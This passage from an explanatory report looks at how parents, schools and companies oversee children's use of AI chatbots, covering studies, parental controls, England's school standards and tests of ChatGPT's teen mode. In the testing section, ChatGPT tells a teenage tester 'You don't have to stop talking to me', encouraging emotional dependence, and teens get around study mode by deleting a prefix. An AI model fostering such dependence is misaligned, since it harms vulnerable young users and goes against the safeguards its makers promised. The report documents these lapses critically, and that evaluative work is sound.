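The children also wore caps that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The main result was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, part of a region that people use to work out what somebody else is thinking. Among the 18 children with usable recordings, the more a child thought Fluffo could perceive, the more activity they showed there when alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68) and the less they showed when a parent joined in (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent can explain Fluffo's odd replies, which saves the child the effort of guessing what the replies mean.

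That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 18 children, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The joint session always came last, when the children had got used to Fluffo. The researchers also measured each session against the average of all three, so a high figure for one session lowers the others. This makes the two correlations partly the same result.

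Children with more activity in this region while alone with Fluffo also said they felt more scared at the end (a correlation of 0.59). However, they rated their mood only once, after the joint session, and hardly any of them were scared. The average rating was 1.27, and the lowest any child gave was 1. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

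The experiment suggests that many young children would welcome a parent joining in. When asked whom they would choose next time, 10 of 20 children wanted both Fluffo and the parent, six wanted only Fluffo and three wanted only the parent. The experiment can't show whether a parent's company changed what the children believed about Fluffo's mind, because they answered those questions only once. It also did not test reliance, since the children were inventing stories and had no facts to accept or reject.

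### Rules at home

Using a chatbot with a parent is more likely to help a child if the parent knows when to doubt it. *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 12 American families in early 2024, before ChatGPT had parental controls. In each family, a child aged 8 to 16 had shared a ChatGPT account with a parent.

Six of the families restricted access, for example by making the child ask permission. In four of these, the child used ChatGPT only with a parent. One couple decided which questions their children could ask and called themselves the "older ChatGPT." Two families had no rules.

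The parents worried mostly about cheating, inappropriate conversations and children no longer thinking for themselves. Only two parents taught their children to check ChatGPT's answers against other sources, and one of them enforced no rules. A family's strictness is therefore a poor indicator of whether the child learns to judge an answer.

Some parents seemed to trust ChatGPT as much as their children did. In one family, a parent and child who disagreed about how to solve a maths problem asked ChatGPT to explain the steps. If ChatGPT had been wrong, the parent's presence might have made matters worse, because the child would have seen an adult accept its answer. Four families relied partly on ChatGPT's own safeguards. "There are limits built in," one parent said. But a filter that blocks violent content doesn't catch factual errors, such as a false date in a history essay.

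Parents can pass on suspicion too. One parent and teenage son asked ChatGPT to find a restaurant near them, and it replied that it could not access their location. Both thought it was lying, and the parent suggested that it knew where they were but wasn't allowed to say so. They often discussed the risks of AI over meals, so the boy was learning to question a chatbot. But he was also learning to look for deceit instead of mistakes, like the six-year-old in Uppsala who thought the AI had lied.

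Parents also can't make rules about use they don't know about. The University of Oulu's *Does your child have a friend who is an AI?* describes a workshop on AI that researchers held in Finland in summer 2025 with children aged 10 to 12. In a survey beforehand, only one parent thought their child had any experience with AI. But the children used it for learning, finding information and entertainment, and many called it a friend. Their teachers were surprised as well.

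These are preliminary findings from one workshop, but they fit EU Kids Online's figures for children of about this age. Some of the Finnish children used the assistant inside WhatsApp, and a parent who sees a child on WhatsApp may assume the child is messaging a friend.

### What companies show parents

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and teenager must link their accounts to use the controls. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. The parent can then turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory, or set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The parent can also schedule study hours, when new conversations start in a mode that asks guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer. Quiet hours and study hours are off by default.

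The parent cannot read conversations or see when the teenager is using ChatGPT, but OpenAI alerts the parent when trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or behaviour that suggests an eating disorder, and when it closes the account over conversations about violence. The alert names the type of concern and may suggest where to find help. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that the company aims to send the alert within an hour of the message that caused it (*How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*). Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

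Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users it believes to be under 18 in a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. Some users give their age when they sign up, and the company estimates it for others. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists clues such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a live selfie or an identity document. The opposite error is harder for a parent to fix, because a 15-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to verify their age. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can do so if the company wrongly decides that a teenager linked to a parent's account has turned 18.

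*ChatGPT for Teens* is an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families. It reports that teenagers with no linked parent still get the teen version of ChatGPT, but nobody receives alerts about them, and they have to set their own quiet hours.

Meta, which owns Instagram, gives parents a little more information. A parent who supervises a teenager's Instagram account can see up to ten topics that the teenager asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, but not the messages. The teenager can see the same list, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. In July 2026, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* announced alerts about suicide and self-harm. The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the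 end of the year.

Google lets children under 13 use its Gemini assistant in some countries, though not in Britain or the European Union, if a parent turns it on in the company's Family Link app. The parent gets an email when the child first opens Gemini. Google adds filters meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have emotions, but leaves much of the explaining to parents. It advises them to tell the child that Gemini is not a friend or somewhere to share secrets, and that it can present false information as fact. This is good advice, but some of the parents Zhang and colleagues interviewed would have needed the same explanation.

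### What schools in England must see

England's Department for Education expects schools to see much more of what pupils do with AI. Its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026), apply to AI products for schools and colleges. Besides not calling itself "I," a product for pupils should record what they type and what it replies. It should alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests danger. Before a school starts using the product, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

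A product should detect signs of distress, such as a sudden rise in night-time use, repeated refusal to end a session and phrases like "no one will help." Teachers should get reports on how long each pupil uses the product, how often pupils ask it to do their thinking and how personal the exchanges are, but the reports should not include the content of personal messages. The product should also have a time limit that pupils can't bypass, after which only a teacher or administrator can restart the session.

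The standards also require a product to withhold a full solution until the pupil has made a genuine attempt, and to avoid expressing unjustified confidence. These requirements address misplaced trust more directly than anything on a parent's dashboard. A teacher who sees in the reports that a pupil keeps asking for complete answers can ask the pupil to explain one. But the reports count requests, so they don't show whether the explanations a pupil accepted were correct.

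Developers can also restrict the topics a product will discuss. Hills and Henkel describe Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp whose makers, including Henkel, limited its conversations to maths and had worrying messages passed to an adult. Such a tutor is less likely to give a child bad advice about a friend, though the child can still believe a wrong answer about fractions.

The table compares these designs by their most likely effect. Few of these effects have direct experimental support.

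| Design | What the adult learns | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours and time limits | Little or nothing about the answers | Less reliance on right and wrong answers alike |
| Study mode | Nothing about particular answers | More work by the child before accepting an answer |
| Memory turned off | Nothing | Perhaps a weaker belief that the chatbot knows the child |
| List of topics | Up to ten subjects from the past week | None, unless the parent starts a conversation |
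| Crisis alert | The type of danger | Less harm, if the adult responds well |
| Age estimation | Usually nothing | Decides whether the other protections apply |
| Teacher's report | Time, requests for answers, personal use | Less reliance, if the teacher follows it up |
| Using the system together | The whole conversation | Better or worse judgment, depending on the adult |

The table includes memory because Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that a chatbot is less likely to form a relationship with a user if it remembers less about them. OpenAI leaves memory on by default for teenagers in most places.

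### Testing the alerts

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch, using accounts on which adults posed as teenagers. Geoffrey Fowler, who works with the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, reported the results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026).

On new accounts linked to a parent, testers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. OpenAI has since disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This delay may explain some of the failures, but Fowler reports others well after it would have ended.

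Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower count for part of the testing and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate, because one conversation contains many prompts and not every prompt about safety should trigger an alert. The hour-long conversations about self-harm are better evidence that the system misses serious cases.

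Age estimation did no better. For a week, testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually stated that they were 13. ChatGPT commented on what people are like at 13, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The system uses account activity over time to estimate age, so it might have moved the accounts later, but a child could get a lot of bad advice before then.

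Other results were mixed. The teen version of ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, the chatbot named a hotline in 23% of answers, down from 33% before the launch. Teenagers could get out of study mode during study hours by deleting a short prefix from their message. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI had said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence.

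The group that ran this test wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. It checked for missed alerts but not for false ones, which also matter. For example, if 50 out of 10,000 teenagers were in serious danger, and software flagged 80% of them and 1% of the others (invented figures), it would flag 40 teenagers who were in danger and about 100 who were not.

A parent who gets no alert could then be somewhat reassured, because only about 10 in 10,000 of the teenagers without a flag would be in danger. But if the software caught only 10% of the teenagers in danger, the figure would be about 45 in 10,000, hardly lower than before, and parents could conclude almost nothing from the lack of an alert. Parents who take it as good news make the same mistake as viewers who trust every unlabeled picture. Fowler mainly worries that OpenAI's marketing will give parents this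 false confidence.

### Children who think a chatbot keeps secrets

Alerts will also surprise children who believe that what they tell a chatbot stays private. Marika, the Polish 16-year-old who confided in a chatbot, believed something like this. If she linked her account to a parent's and wrote about hurting herself, a reviewer at OpenAI might read the conversation and her parent might hear about it. She would then discover her mistake when she was least able to cope with it.

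She might then form another wrong belief, that her parent has been reading everything. This could lead her to stop asking for help or to switch to a chatbot without controls, a risk CIOL's *OpenAI parental controls* also raises. To avoid both mistakes, she would need to know beforehand what sets off an alert, who reads the conversation and what her parent will learn. England's standards point developers to a code from the country's data protection regulator, which says children should be clearly told if anyone is monitoring them. Meta's decision to show teenagers the same list of topics as their parents serves the same purpose.

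A clear explanation will lead some teenagers to confide less. Many have questions they can't take to a parent, about sex or drinking, for example, and may only use a confidential source. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, says that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know when a child may be at risk of self-harm. He supports Meta's alerts because Meta sends them after a careful review. OpenAI similarly leaves the conversation itself out of its alerts, and says in an update to *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that its alerts about violence should not cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

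These limits answer the objection fairly well for a teenager who has a caring parent but would rather not discuss everything with them, but not for a teenager whose parent is the problem. Even a short notice that a child has talked about self-harm could be dangerous in a violent home, and OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian. England's standards avoid part of this problem by having the alert go to a trained member of staff, who can decide whether it is safe to tell the family. A company could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, though someone would have to check that this person was suitable.

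Another objection to human review is that strangers read a teenager's most private messages. But in the invented example, about 100 of the 140 flags were false alarms. Without reviewers, about 100 families would get a frightening message for no reason, and their children would learn that a dark joke or a sad poem can alert their parents. Review seems worth the loss of privacy if it is limited to serious flags and teenagers know about it.

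### Adults with nobody watching

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes an optional alert for adults. A user aged 18 or over can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained reviewers look at the conversation, and if they agree that the situation may be serious, the contact gets a short message without any of the chat.

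Two parts of this design might be worth copying for teenagers. Users pick someone they trust, and before anyone reads the conversation, they learn that this person may be notified. OpenAI doesn't promise a similar warning in its instructions for linked teen accounts. But adults have to set up the feature in advance, and those who don't expect to need it probably won't.

Some of the other tools also work for adults, who can turn off memory, use study mode or show a chatbot's answer to a friend. The friend will help most if she knows the subject or checks the answer against a source other than that chatbot.

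None of the alerts covers ordinary misplaced trust by users of any age. Nothing in Kathy's conversation about her chest pain suggests suicide, an eating disorder or violence, so even a perfect alert system would not have notified anyone that she had accepted the chatbot's reassurance. Likewise, if an adult who lives alone asks the same question, nobody else will know they accepted the answer unless it gives them a reason to call a doctor.
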